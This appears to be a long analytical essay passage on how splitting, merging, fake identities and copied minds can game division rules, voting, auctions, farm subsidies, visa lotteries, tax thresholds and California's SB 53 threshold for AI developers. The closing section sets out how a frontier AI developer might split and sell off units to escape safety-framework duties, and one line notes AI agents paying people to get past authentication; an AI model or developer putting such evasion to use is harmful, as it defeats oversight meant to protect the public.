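Under some rules, either splitting or merging can pay, depending on the size of the estate, so claimants who can predict that size know which to do. One is the Talmud rule, which mathematicians reconstructed from an ancient text about a man whose estate could not cover his three wives' claims. When the estate is less than half the total claimed, the rule gives everyone equal awards, capped at half of each claim. Above that point, it imposes equal losses, with the same cap. In de Frutos's example, the claims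 are 100, 200, 300 and 400. With an estate of 400, the largest creditor gets 125, but would get 175 after splitting into two. With an estate of 700, the two smallest creditors get about 167 between them, but would get 200 after merging.

### Rules close to proportional

Rules that are nearly proportional might seem nearly as safe. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, describes a continuous family of rules that makes it possible to check. He requires the consistency condition for pairs of claimants and two conditions about revised estimates:

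- If the estate turns out to be smaller than announced, the rule can treat the awards already made as the new claims, and the result is the same as starting again.
- If it turns out to be larger, the rule can divide the extra among the unpaid parts of the claims, again with the same result as starting again.

If the rule also treats equal claims equally, it must belong to a family indexed by a single number θ. For finite θ other than zero, a claim c receives the award x that satisfies

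e^(θx) − 1 = λ(e^(θc) − 1)

with the same λ for everyone. As θ approaches zero the rule becomes proportional. As θ goes to minus infinity it becomes equal awards, and as θ goes to plus infinity it becomes equal losses. Among the rules that meet his conditions, Schlegel proves that those that resist merging are exactly the members of the family with θ at or below zero, and those that resist splitting are exactly the ones with θ at or above zero. Only the proportional rule is in both groups, so even a tiny departure from it makes one of the moves profitable somewhere.

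How profitable is a different question. Applying the formula to the bakers gives the following:

| Rule | Co-op's award with one claim of 60 | With two claims of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 50 | 60 |
| Schlegel's family, θ = −0.01 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Proportional | 40 | 40 |
| Schlegel's family, θ = 0.01 | 38.9 | 37.7 |
| Equal losses | 35 | 26.7 |

At θ = −0.01, splitting gains the bakers only 1.2 sacks, which may not be worth the paperwork. But the effect of θ depends on the absolute size of the claims. If the claims and the supply are ten times larger, the same rule gives the co-op about 483 sacks as one claimant and about 559 as two. A designer who tested the rule only on small quantities would badly underestimate the incentive to split.

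### Manipulations that proportionality doesn't stop

The proportional rule takes claims as given, so a claimant can also lie about them. In the bakers' example, an extra sack of entitlement is worth about 0.4 sacks to the co-op. The co-op therefore gains by claiming more than 60 if exaggerating by a sack costs less than that, and by claiming less than 60 if proving a sack of true entitlement costs more. If proving each sack costs half a sack, for instance, it would claim only about 44.

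*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) finds that the proportional rule guarantees truthful claims only if honest proof is free and each falsely claimed unit costs at least a full unit. With three claimants, a relative of the Talmud rule keeps everyone truthful as long as honest proof costs at most a third of each unit claimed and false claims cost at least two thirds. But that rule isn't proportional, so it rewards splitting or merging. Together with de Frutos's theorem, the result for the proportional rule means that if honest proof costs anything, no rule can guarantee truthful claims and also resist both splitting and merging.

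An AI may face the same choice. If it can easily measure resources directly, for example by counting sacks in a store, proportional protection looks attractive. If it has to rely on what organisations report, the designer must decide whether false reports or false entities are the bigger danger.

Participants can also change who takes part without splitting or merging. Bonifacio (2023), in *Variable population manipulations of reallocation rules in economies with single-peaked preferences*, studies groups that redistribute something, such as teaching hours, that each member wants a particular amount of. In what he calls pre-delivery, one member privately gives another the trade that the rule would have assigned, and the other then stays away. Every rule in the family he examines is immune to merging, and a proportional version is also immune to splitting, but none is immune to pre-delivery.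 His setting differs from a bankruptcy, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it shows that a rule can be immune to splitting and merging and still be open to manipulation through other changes in who takes part.

### What a new entity costs

So far creating an entity has been free. Go back to the rule that lets each organisation keep √x sacks, and suppose that setting up and running a company costs the bakers the equivalent of k sacks. If they divide their x sacks equally among n companies, each company keeps √(x/n). The total is √(nx), and after costs the bakers have

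√(nx) − kn

Equal shares are best because the curve flattens, so moving a sack from a larger company to a smaller one always raises the total. Each further company adds less than the one before. The bakers should stop when the gain from one more company has fallen to its cost, which happens at

n = x/(4k²)

With 100 sacks and a cost of one sack's worth per company, the best number of companies is 25. Together they keep 50 sacks and cost 25, which leaves a net benefit of 25, compared with 9 for a single organisation. If the cost per company falls by half, the best number rises to 100. Each company then keeps its one sack, so the AI can requisition nothing. The bakers spend 50 sacks' worth on companies instead of 25, even though each company is cheaper.

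In this example the process ends at 100 because there is no more grain to protect, but many kinds of protection have no such limit. If √x were instead the number of hours that human reviewers must spend before the AI touches an organisation's property, with costs also measured in hours, the best number of companies would be 2,500 at a cost of 0.1 hours per company and 250,000 at a cost of 0.01.

Software that handles the paperwork lowers k, and the formula implies that the number of entities grows with the square of the reduction. Predictions based on how few companies exploited a rule in the past could therefore be badly wrong. But the real cost per company may not fall smoothly, and coordinating thousands of companies could add costs that the model leaves out.

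How the best number of entities responds to the cost of each one depends on the shape of P. If P(x) is x raised to the power a, with a between 0 and 1, halving the cost multiplies the best number by 2^(1/a), as long as splitting was already worthwhile. That is a factor of 4 when a is 0.5, but only about 2.2 when a is 0.9. Under a flat rule that gives every entity one unit of protection, extra entities are not worth creating if each costs more than one unit, but if each costs less, there is no limit to how many are worth creating. Under proportional protection, a second entity adds cost but no protection, so one is best however small the cost.

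The town could discourage splitting by charging a fee to register each company. Under the square-root rule, a second company would gain the co-op about 4.1 sacks, so a fee slightly above that would deter it from splitting. But every organisation with fewer than about 17 sacks would then pay more to register than its protection is worth. A larger store also takes a larger fee to deter, because the gain from a second company grows with the square root of the store. The town could charge only for extra companies, but then somebody would have to work out which companies are extras, which the fee was meant to make unnecessary.

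### The price of proportionality

Proportional protection removes the incentive to split or merge, and it needs no test of who controls whom. Its drawback is that wealthier owners get more protection. If P(x) = cx, a merchant with 1,000 sacks gets ten times as much protection as the co-op with its 100. The co-op has forty members, so he gets 400 times as much as each baker. A person who owns nothing gets no protection. That may be acceptable for sharing out a bankrupt firm's assets, but it would be a terrible way to decide how carefully an AI should avoid harming people, because many of those who most need protection own very little.

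A designer can restore some equality by fixing the list of entities. Ju and colleagues consider a fixed set of at least three entities that can transfer claims to one another but can't create new ones. Under a few further conditions, including that scaling all the quantities scales the awards by the same factor, the rules that resist such transfers are the mixtures of equal and proportional division. A designer could therefore divide half the supply equally and half by claims. In the earlier example with 100 sacks and a rival bakery, the co-op would get 45 sacks. But if it could register a second company, it would get about 53, so the equal part is safe only if nobody can add an entity.

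Another option is to protect people equally and ignore organisations. This discourages merging, since two people who merge lose one of their shares. It would reward splitting, but a human being can't split, so the remaining danger is that somebody invents fake people.

The framework of Ju and colleagues also covers rules that combine several characteristics of an entity. An organisation with x sacks and m members could receive ax + bm units of protection, where a and b are weights the designer chooses. The bakers then have protection even if their store is empty, and dividing the co-op into three companies gains them nothing as long as each baker counts once. If all forty bakers join all three companies and the AI counts them in each, the bm part of their protection triples.

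## Equal protection for every entity: fake identities and copies

When protection is shared equally among people, companies can no longer gain more of it by splitting, but anyone who invents fake people can. Suppose the distributor's AI gives every baker in town one vote on how to ration flour, and deals with the bakers only through online accounts. A baker who opens five accounts then has five votes. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many false identities to gain influence or benefits.

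### What strangers can prove about themselves

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed the problem of fake identities in peer-to-peer networks, which protect a file by storing copies on several strangers' computers. If three of those computers are really one machine using three identities, its owner can destroy all three copies.

His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption. Each honest participant presents one identity, and dishonest participants can do anything their resources allow. There is no trusted authority, so a participant can learn about the others only by testing them or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

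Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. Douceur examines three such tests:

- Communication: ask for identities and accept only the replies that arrive within a set time.
- Storage: send each identity a large block of unique data that can't be compressed, then ask for excerpts to check that it has kept the whole block.
- Computation: send each identity a number and ask for two more that, when a hash function scrambles all three together, produce a result ending in n zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking one stays easy.

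He then proves four results about how these tests fail.

1. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can present at least ten identities.
2. If the tests don't all happen at once, one attacker can present any number of identities, because it can pass one test, free its resources and take the next.
3. If participants accept anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q attackers can vouch for any number of fakes. A smaller group with enough resources to pass as q can do the same.
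4. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different name to each group of q of them. With 1,000 honest participants and three vouchers required, it can get 333 identities accepted.

Testing therefore works only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur says no large system can meet these conditions. He hasn't proved this, but it's hard to dispute when some participants own phones and others own data centres. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits him with proving that only a trusted certifying authority could eliminate the problem. It adds that he offers no way to ensure that the authority gives each entity only one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks.

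The first result also undermines equality. If each identity requires a fixed amount of computing power, an owner can have as many identities as her computers can support. The AI's designer would believe that the rule treats everyone equally, when it gives protection in proportion to wealth.

### Winning an auction for nothing

A designer can also accept that some names are false and try to make them useless. A mechanism is false-name-proof if nobody can ever do better than by bidding or voting honestly under a single identity. Economists and computer scientists first studied this property in auctions.

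Suppose the town auctions two items, A and B. A rival values the pair at 6 and an attacker values it at 5, and neither has any use for one item alone. The standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule gives the items to whichever combination of bids has the highest total. Each bidder then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = (the others' best total without this bidder) − (the others' total with this bidder)

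If both bid honestly, the rival wins and pays 5 − 0 = 5. Overbidding under one name doesn't help the attacker. A bid of 7 for the pair would win, but the attacker would pay 6 for something worth 5.

Now the attacker uses two names, bidding 7 for A under the first and 7 for B under the second. The total of 14 beats the rival's 6, so each name wins its item. Without the first name's bid, the best choice would be to give B to the second name, for a total of 7, since the rival offers only 6. With the first name's bid, the others' total is also 7, so the first name pays 7 − 7 = 0. By the same calculation, the second name also pays 0. The attacker gets both items for free, the seller loses the 5 it would have earned, and the items go to the person who values them less.

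The trick works because the rule calculates each name's effect separately. Together the names prevent the rival from winning the pair, but removing either one would still leave the other's bid of 7 competing with the rival's. A boundary-based constraint would have the same gap if it held each entity responsible only for harm that wouldn't have happened without it. If two companies with the same owner each dam the stream that drives the co-op's mill, each can truthfully say that the mill would have stopped anyway.

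The attacker needs a good guess of the rival's valuation. If the rival had valued the pair at 13, the attacker would have paid 13 − 7 = 6 under each name, or 12 in total, for something worth 5.

Better payment rules can't completely solve the problem. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proved that no false-name-proof auction always gives the items to the bidders who value them most. The proof compares three situations. In the numerical version below, a rival values the two items at 8 together and at nothing separately.

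1. Two separate bidders want one item each and value it at 7. Both should win, since 14 is more than 8. Either would still have won after bidding just over 1, so neither can have to pay more than about 1, or lower bids would pay off.
2. One bidder values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. She should win both. She could pose as the two bidders in the first situation, so the auction can't charge her more than about 2, or she would split.
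3. One bidder values each item at 3 and the pair at 6. The rival should win. But if she claims to value each item at 7, she looks just like the bidder in the second situation and gets both for about 2. Lying gains her about 4.

So an auction that always picks the right winners must reward either false names or false values. The VCG rule is safe from false names if extra items become less useful the more a bidder already has, but the attack above didn't meet that condition because each item was useless without the other.

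Another option is to accept some wrong winners. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes an auction in which each winner pays the highest competing bid that overlaps with its own items. Both of the attacker's names overlap with the rival's bid of 6, so the attacker would pay 6 under each name, or 12 in total. But this auction considers the highest bidder first. If one honest baker valued A at 4 and another valued B at 4, the rival would win both items with its bid of 6, although they are worth a total of 8 to the bakers.

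### Voting under false names

False names do even more damage to voting, because voters don't pay for what they win. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considered rules, including lotteries, that treat all voters alike and all options alike. He also required that nobody ever gains by staying away or by casting extra votes. The rules that meet these conditions are exactly the ones of this form:

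- With some fixed probability k, choose an option at random and ignore the votes.
- Otherwise, draw two options at random. If at least one person voted and every vote prefers the same one of the two, choose that one. If the votes disagree, toss a fair coin.

The designer can choose only k. Even if k is zero, a vote of 100 to 1 between two options is decided by a coin toss. With ten options, the draw includes any given option only one time in five, so a town that unanimously wants one option will usually get a different one.

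Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, weakened the condition so that it rules out only gains from repeating one's own ballot. They still found that no rule without a lottery can meet this condition, never reward abstaining, and treat all options alike. Under a rule that meets the first two requirements, a repeated ballot can't make the result better for the voter, or she would gain from a false name. It can't make the result worse either, or a second person with the same ballot would do better not to vote. A hundred identical ballots therefore give the same result as one.

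Rules that favour one outcome can do better. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on choosing a set of objects when voters judge each object separately. In that work, a rule can include an object if at least one voter supports it, or only if every voter does. Requiring everyone's support gives each voter a veto, as the distributor's consent rule does, so extra names gain a voter nothing unless the AI pays for consent. But anyone who gets a single identity accepted can block everything.

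Another solution is to make false names costly. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, a tied vote gives each of two options a 50% chance, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leader's chance. If winning is worth 1 to a voter, an extra vote is worth at most 0.01, so nobody casts one if a new identity costs more than that. An option that leads by 25 votes still loses a quarter of the time, but leads are usually large when there are many voters. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) proved in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that the best rule of this kind picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But if groups can share the cost of fake votes, even the best rule that resists this has a fairly low chance of picking the majority's choice.

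### Minds that can be copied

An AI that discovers the baker is invented can take her off the list because she has no interests, but a copied mind may have some. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems that matter morally and can reproduce as fast as people can supply hardware. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one.

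If each copy counts as a new person, equal votes would give digital minds an overwhelming majority and control of taxes and property law. In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo asked whether an AI that makes ten million copies of itself every second should get a vote for each. Equal payments would also shrink as digital minds multiply. If a town shares a million coins among 1,000 people, each gets 1,000. After 99,000 digital minds join them, everyone gets ten. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal income could fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the lower amount that keeps a digital mind running. Giving the money to whoever benefits most could be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

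A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this conflates one mind having an unusually strong claim with many minds having a strong claim collectively. Copying produces only the second. Someone who thinks that small claims shouldn't add up to outweigh a large one could therefore resist the argument about resources, but not the one about elections, because elections add up votes by design.

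Shulman and Bostrom test possible remedies by asking whether humans with the same abilities would accept them. If people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, they argue, societies would probably restrict reproduction. Societies could require creators to post a bond large enough to cover the new mind's needs. That would protect the welfare budget, but a rich creator could still produce as many voters as she could afford. Birth permits would limit the number of voters, but they would restrict reproductive freedom and give whoever issues them a great deal of influence over future elections.

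For exact duplicates, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their own voting power with their copies. This would remove the electoral gain from copying, since a thousand copies would together have no more votes than the original had. But copies that live separate lives may come to disagree, and after ten rounds of doubling, each would have only 1/1,024 of a vote because of its ancestry. That is in tension with a principle they discuss, that minds which differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status, though equal moral status may not require equal votes. Sharing also works only for things that can be divided, such as votes. A right not to be harmed would protect hardly anyone if it were split among a thousand copies.

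Another response is to give humans special privileges, perhaps because communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that favouring community members wouldn't exclude an AI adviser or assistant, and people may have closer ties to such an AI than to strangers abroad.

Developers could instead create digital minds that willingly support human rights and privileges. The objection is that shaping a mind's preferences before it exists bypasses its will. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway, and might be able to do so without creating inner conflict. This is a good answer to the complaint that developers are choosing preferences at all, but a less convincing defence of choosing ones that happen to benefit the people in charge.

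They also compare ways of dividing all resources. Giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans could leave both groups very well off, if digital minds make the world vastly richer. If each group's share were fixed, copying digital minds couldn't reduce the human share, because the copies would only divide the digital minds' share further. They acknowledge that the hard part is making the arrangement last when one side greatly outnumbers the other.

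### Counting digital minds

Giving each digital mind one share requires deciding what counts as one digital mind. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews recent work in which the candidates include the underlying model, a persona (a character that the model plays) and a single running instance. It describes a proposal in which Marks, Lindsey and Olah favour the assistant persona over the model, but also notes that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. If one model plays three characters across a million conversations, there could be one, three or a million digital minds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the same question about an agent that launches seventeen instances of itself for one job.

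In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He includes systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, without claiming that they are conscious. He counts them by their relationships with users, so one model acting as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. That is reasonable for a forecast, but as a rule for protection it would let a company create more protected minds by signing up more users. Counting computation instead avoids the question of identity, but it would give inefficient software more protection than efficient software that does the same thing.

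### One credential per human being

Humans are easier to count. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a human being, and each issuer gives a person at most one. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) traces the idea to blockchain projects that wanted to stop Sybil attacks and tried several ways of checking people, including face scans and tests meant to be easy only for humans. The credential relies on a trusted authority, as Douceur's solution did, but adds cryptography that lets holders prove they are human without revealing who they are.

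*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a version based on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer by December 2026. A person's wallet shows their identity document to an issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. A token shows a website that some person vouches for the visitor, but not who. If the issuer gives each person k tokens per period, nobody can appear as more than k visitors on a site in that period. If a site accepts several issuers, their limits add up, so four issuers with one token each allow four identities.

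The limit doesn't work yet. Issuers count tokens against a pseudonym, and current wallet designs let users delete a pseudonym and generate another. If this were fixed and the limit were set at one, the attacker in the auction would have only one name, and majority voting would be possible again.

Credentials don't stop people from selling their identities. Porcelli cites research on Idena, a blockchain that used live tests to check that its members were human. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and many of the people who had passed the tests were at best being paid for access to their keys. He also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting past authentication, at a median price of $25. A token also doesn't show that a human is using it. Porcelli accepts this because a program can use only its owner's allowance, so an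 owner who launches a thousand agents doesn't gain a thousand identities.

His system excludes anyone without an EU identity document in a wallet, including residents of other countries and people who don't own a suitable device. A government can also cut someone off by revoking their document, although tokens already issued work until they expire. World, a private project that scans irises, doesn't require an identity document, but by its own count has verified only about 18 million people. All these systems avoid the problem of copies by issuing credentials only to humans, so Shulman and Bostrom's worry about discrimination applies to them too.

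How much the exclusions matter depends on what the credential is for. When the AI rations flour, each fake baker takes some from the real ones, so strict checks may be worth a few wrongful refusals, especially if people can appeal. When the AI decides whom it must not hurt, believing in someone who doesn't exist usually leads only to needless caution, while overlooking a real person could get them killed. Making protection from harm depend on a credential would be a serious mistake, because a refugee without a phone would then have no protection. A more lenient list can still be abused. Someone could register a hundred imaginary residents at a warehouse to keep the AI out, and the AI would have to send somebody to look inside.

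## Splitting to multiply an allowance or stay below a threshold

Setting up a company is legal and often sensible, whereas inventing people is usually fraud. So a government that gives every company its own allowance, or imposes a duty only above a certain size, can expect more companies, and smaller ones. Auditors and economists have measured how strongly people respond to such rules.

### One farm, twenty-one persons

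In the 1980s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) topped up farmers' incomes when crop prices were low and paid them to leave some land idle. Congress capped these payments at $50,000 per "person" per year, but a person could be a human being, a corporation, a trust or an estate. *Farm Payments* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains how USDA counted persons. A corporation was a separate person if no shareholder owned more than half of it. USDA combined two corporations only if the same two or more people owned more than half of both. The rule for combining corporations is an aggregation rule, which treats several entities as one because they share an owner or controller.

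Because of the words "more than half", three people could form three corporations, each owned equally by a different pair, and have six allowances between them. In general, n people could form n(n − 1)/2 such corporations and, counting their own, have n(n + 1)/2 allowances. A father and his five adult children had six allowances in 1985, worth up to $300,000. In 1986 they formed 15 such corporations and had 21 allowances, worth up to $1,050,000, although their land had grown only from 5,841 acres to 6,870. If USDA had been able to combine corporations whenever the same person owned "50 percent or more", the 15 corporations would have added only one allowance.

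Other farms added investors. A management firm raised its limit from $50,000 to $1.4 million by leasing 6,660 acres in equal parcels to 28 people, two of whom were ten years old. After GAO asked questions, USDA decided that none of the 28 qualified and began trying to recover the money. It also said that this kind of arrangement was legal if done properly.

USDA had no central record of reorganisations, so GAO drew a random sample of 1,800 persons who had first received payments between 1984 and 1986, and sent questionnaires to the 986 county offices that paid them. GAO counted a new person if a reorganisation had created it and someone else in the same operation had received at least $40,000 the year before. On this basis, reorganisations added about 1,400 persons in 1984, 1,900 in 1985 and 5,700 in 1986. GAO put the extra cost over the three years at $328 million, and projected that the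 total would reach $2.3 billion by 1989 if the trend continued.

GAO didn't try to prove why anyone had reorganised, and some families probably did so for tax or inheritance reasons. It also found that fewer than one in five producers with a financial reason to reorganise did so. That low rate may not carry over to AI systems, for which the paperwork would be less of an obstacle.

### Counting the people behind the companies

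In 1987, USDA proposed attribution to persons as a remedy, which means ignoring intermediate entities and assigning a benefit or duty to the human beings behind them. A payment to a corporation would count against its owners' personal limits, so owning a second corporation would gain them nothing. The corporation's own limit would be $50,000 for each member who actively farmed.

GAO supported the plan but found a gap in the draft. Suppose four people own a corporation and three of them farm actively, both there and on their own land. The corporation can receive $150,000, or $37,500 for each owner. The fourth owner has no farm of his own, so under the existing definition he isn't a "person" and has no personal limit. He could buy shares in any number of such corporations and collect from all of them. Attribution works only if benefits can be attributed to everyone who can receive them.

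A simpler option was to give every entity a single allowance and count it against the owners' limits. This would stop people from creating entities, but GAO objected that the allowance of a four-person partnership would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, so the partners would dissolve it and farm separately.

Congress instead chose what GAO called a "less rigorous approach", which took effect in 1989. GAO judged its effect on spending to be limited in *Agriculture Payments* (1991). The 2008 farm law introduced attribution to individuals and stopped farmers from collecting extra payments by operating several farms. The USDA magazine *Amber Waves* (2008) predicted that few people would be affected, because the main losers were unmarried farmers who had used the old rule to double their payments. Officials now trace ownership through four levels of companies, according to the Congressional Research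 Service's *U.S. Farm Program Eligibility and Payment Limits Under the 2018 Farm Bill*.

Farms could still gain allowances by adding people, because a general partnership had one allowance for each active member, and a member could qualify by helping to manage the farm. GAO's *Farm Programs* (2018) describes an operation with 22 members, 16 of whom claimed to be managers. Of the 50 operations with the highest payments in 2015, 49 were general partnerships, and the 50 averaged 8.3 members and $884,495 in payments. USDA has since allowed at most three members to qualify through management in partnerships and joint ventures that include non-relatives, but it set no such limit for families. It is also hard to check who really manages a farm. GAO's *Farm Programs* (2020) examined 27 official reviews of such claims, and only six included interviews.

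A 2025 law then gave other businesses the same treatment as partnerships. Through crop year 2025, a limited liability company (LLC) had one allowance however many members it had. From 2026, an LLC that hasn't chosen to be taxed as a corporation has one for each qualifying member. *USDA Issues New Payment Limitation and Eligibility Rules* (Tidgren, 2026) gives the example of an LLC that Bob and Sue own equally. With a basic limit of $155,000 per person, the company's maximum doubles to $310,000. If two partnerships own the LLC, one consisting of Bob and his daughter and the other of Sue and hers, officials look through both partnerships and count four people, so the maximum is $620,000.

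USDA (2026) describes this as equitable treatment of business entities, and it is hard to see why a farm's legal form should decide how much help it gets. But general partners are liable for the partnership's debts, which gave them a reason to be careful about whom they admitted. Members of an LLC don't take on that liability, so a farm can now add members to get extra allowances with less risk. Each member still has to contribute labour or management, although paid work now counts.

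The law also weakened a separate income test. An LLC with an average income of $1.2 million used to be ineligible for many payments because it exceeded the $900,000 cap. Now the test applies only to the owners, so Bob and Sue's company qualifies if neither of them exceeds the cap. Farms had until September 2026 to file their new structures, so it is too early to measure the effect.

The farm cases suggest that if the distributor's AI assigned protection to individual bakers, the co-op would stop creating more companies and start signing up members who have never baked.

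### One worker, several employers

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire skilled workers from abroad. The annual caps are 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery when employers register more workers than that. Through the lottery for fiscal year 2024, a worker registered by several employers had a separate entry for each registration. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, puts that year's selection rate at about 24.8%, so three registrations gave a worker about a 57% chance of selection, compared with about 25% for one. Existing employers could each register the same worker, so nobody had to create a company to gain from this.

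From fiscal year 2025, USCIS entered each worker once. As Locke Immigration's *H-1B Lottery 2026* explains, a selected worker with several job offers can choose which employer files the petition. EIG Law's *FY26 H-1B Cap Selection Numbers Released by USCIS* gives the official counts:

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For workers registered once | For workers registered more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
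| 2023 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 |

The new rule probably caused most of the drop in 2025. Multiple registrations fell by 88%, while registrations for workers with only one rose by about 73,000, as you would expect if many workers who used to have several now had one. Some multiple registrations had always been honest, because some workers have several job offers. USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) reports an average of 1.06 registrations per worker in 2025 and 1.01 in 2026.

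The further fall in 2026 is harder to attribute to the rule. About 69% of it came from workers with a single registration, who had never benefited from the old loophole. The registration fee rose from $10 to $215 that year, according to Nepyork's *USCIS Completes H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process for 85,000 Work Visas*, and demand for foreign workers may also have weakened. The number of employers rose from about 52,700 to 57,600, according to Ogletree Deakins, but the average employer submitted about six registrations, down from nine in 2025.

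This reform worked faster than the farm reforms, probably because a worker is easier to count than an active farmer. USCIS only needs to know whether two registrations name the same person, and it rejects registrations with invalid passport details. Newer rules favour higher wages by giving some workers more lottery entries, but Faegre Drinker (2026) says each worker still counts only once towards the cap. An employer who wants better odds now has a reason to offer a higher wage, which costs more than finding a second employer to submit a registration.

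### Japanese companies just below a tax threshold

When Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989, it let businesses with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) use a simplified calculation. A business normally subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases from the tax it collects on its sales. Under the simplified scheme, most businesses could assume that their taxed purchases came to 80% of sales, and so paid 0.6% of sales. Companies whose purchases were really lower than that kept the difference:

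saving = 0.03 × sales × (v − 0.2)

Here v is value added as a share of sales. A company with sales of 500 million yen and a v of 0.35 saved 2.25 million yen a year, about $15,000. A similar company with sales of a billion yen saved nothing, but if it split into two equal companies, they saved 4.5 million yen in total. The law had an aggregation rule for such cases, but companies could easily avoid it.

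In November 1988, as the tax was going through parliament, a trucking group called S-Line founded a subsidiary with the same representative, address and telephone number as one of its existing companies. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. They probably counted as separate taxpayers, because they were in different industry categories and the group held less than half the voting shares.

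To find out how common this was, Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, used a survey of listed companies and their domestic subsidiaries. He compared the sizes of 13,760 companies in 1988 with those of 15,901 in 1990, reweighting the later sample to match the earlier one's mix of industries, regions, ages and other characteristics. The share with sales between 400 and 500 million yen rose from 3.5% to 3.8%, and the share with sales between 500 million and a billion yen fell from 13.1% to 12.4%. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when there was no threshold at 500 million yen, showed no significant shift. Heavy smoothing of the data hides the shift between 1988 and 1990.

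Companies could also have caused the shift in sizes by holding back sales or reporting them falsely, so Onji looked for evidence of splitting in 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. He estimated how likely a new subsidiary was to have sales below 500 million yen, allowing for its age, industry, region and parent's size, and for economic growth. The likelihood was 7.3 percentage points higher for those founded in the first two years of the tax than for those founded before anyone expected it. From this he calculated that the tax accounted for 10.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991. A second method gave 12.7%.

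Companies responded quickly, with splits peaking 8 to 16 months after the tax began, though splitting saved only about $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company. Groups often separated their transport divisions, which probably cost little because those divisions already ran fairly independently. Splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, only 3.4% of the revenue the government lost through its special treatment of small businesses. Most of the rest went to companies that would have qualified without splitting.

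In October 1991 the government lowered the threshold to 400 million yen and brought the assumed purchases closer to each industry's real ones. But companies had already started founding fewer small subsidiaries in the second half of 1990. Onji thinks that by then they had split off the parts that were cheapest to separate. If so, the amendment caused only part of the decline.

The estimate has several other weaknesses. Onji couldn't observe motives. Japan's economic bubble was also encouraging people to found companies, though his comparison of small with large subsidiaries should remove much of that effect. The subsidiaries belong to groups headed by listed companies, while fewer than 5% of Japanese corporations were affiliated with another in 2001. He expected a stronger response in industries with more to gain, but the evidence for this is mixed. The abstract of the published version,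 Onji (2009), reports the clustering below the threshold but not the 10.7% or 12.7% estimate. The clustering is therefore better established than the exact share of new companies created because of the tax.

### California's threshold for AI developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which DLA Piper (2025) describes as those that "together with their affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both.

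Large developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Smaller frontier developers don't need one, but they still have to publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Suppose a firm with $1.2 billion in revenue divides into three companies with $400 million each. One trains the models, one runs the data centres and one sells access. If the founders keep control of all three, the company that trains the models is still a large frontier developer, because the three are affiliates and the law adds their revenues together.

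Suppose the founders sell the three companies to unrelated owners, and only long-term contracts connect them. The training company now has $400 million in revenue and no affiliates. Once its revenue for a full calendar year is below the threshold, it needs no framework, even if the same staff are still training the same model for the same customers.

Whether this works depends on what counts as control. An exclusive contract that let the sales company decide which models to train might amount to control, even without shared ownership. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, so a fund with large stakes in all three companies might make them affiliates of one another. The farm corporations and S-Line show how officials can miss connections if they look only at shareholdings. The family's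 corporations stopped at exactly 50%, and S-Line's group held less than half the shares of a company that shared a telephone with its sister company.

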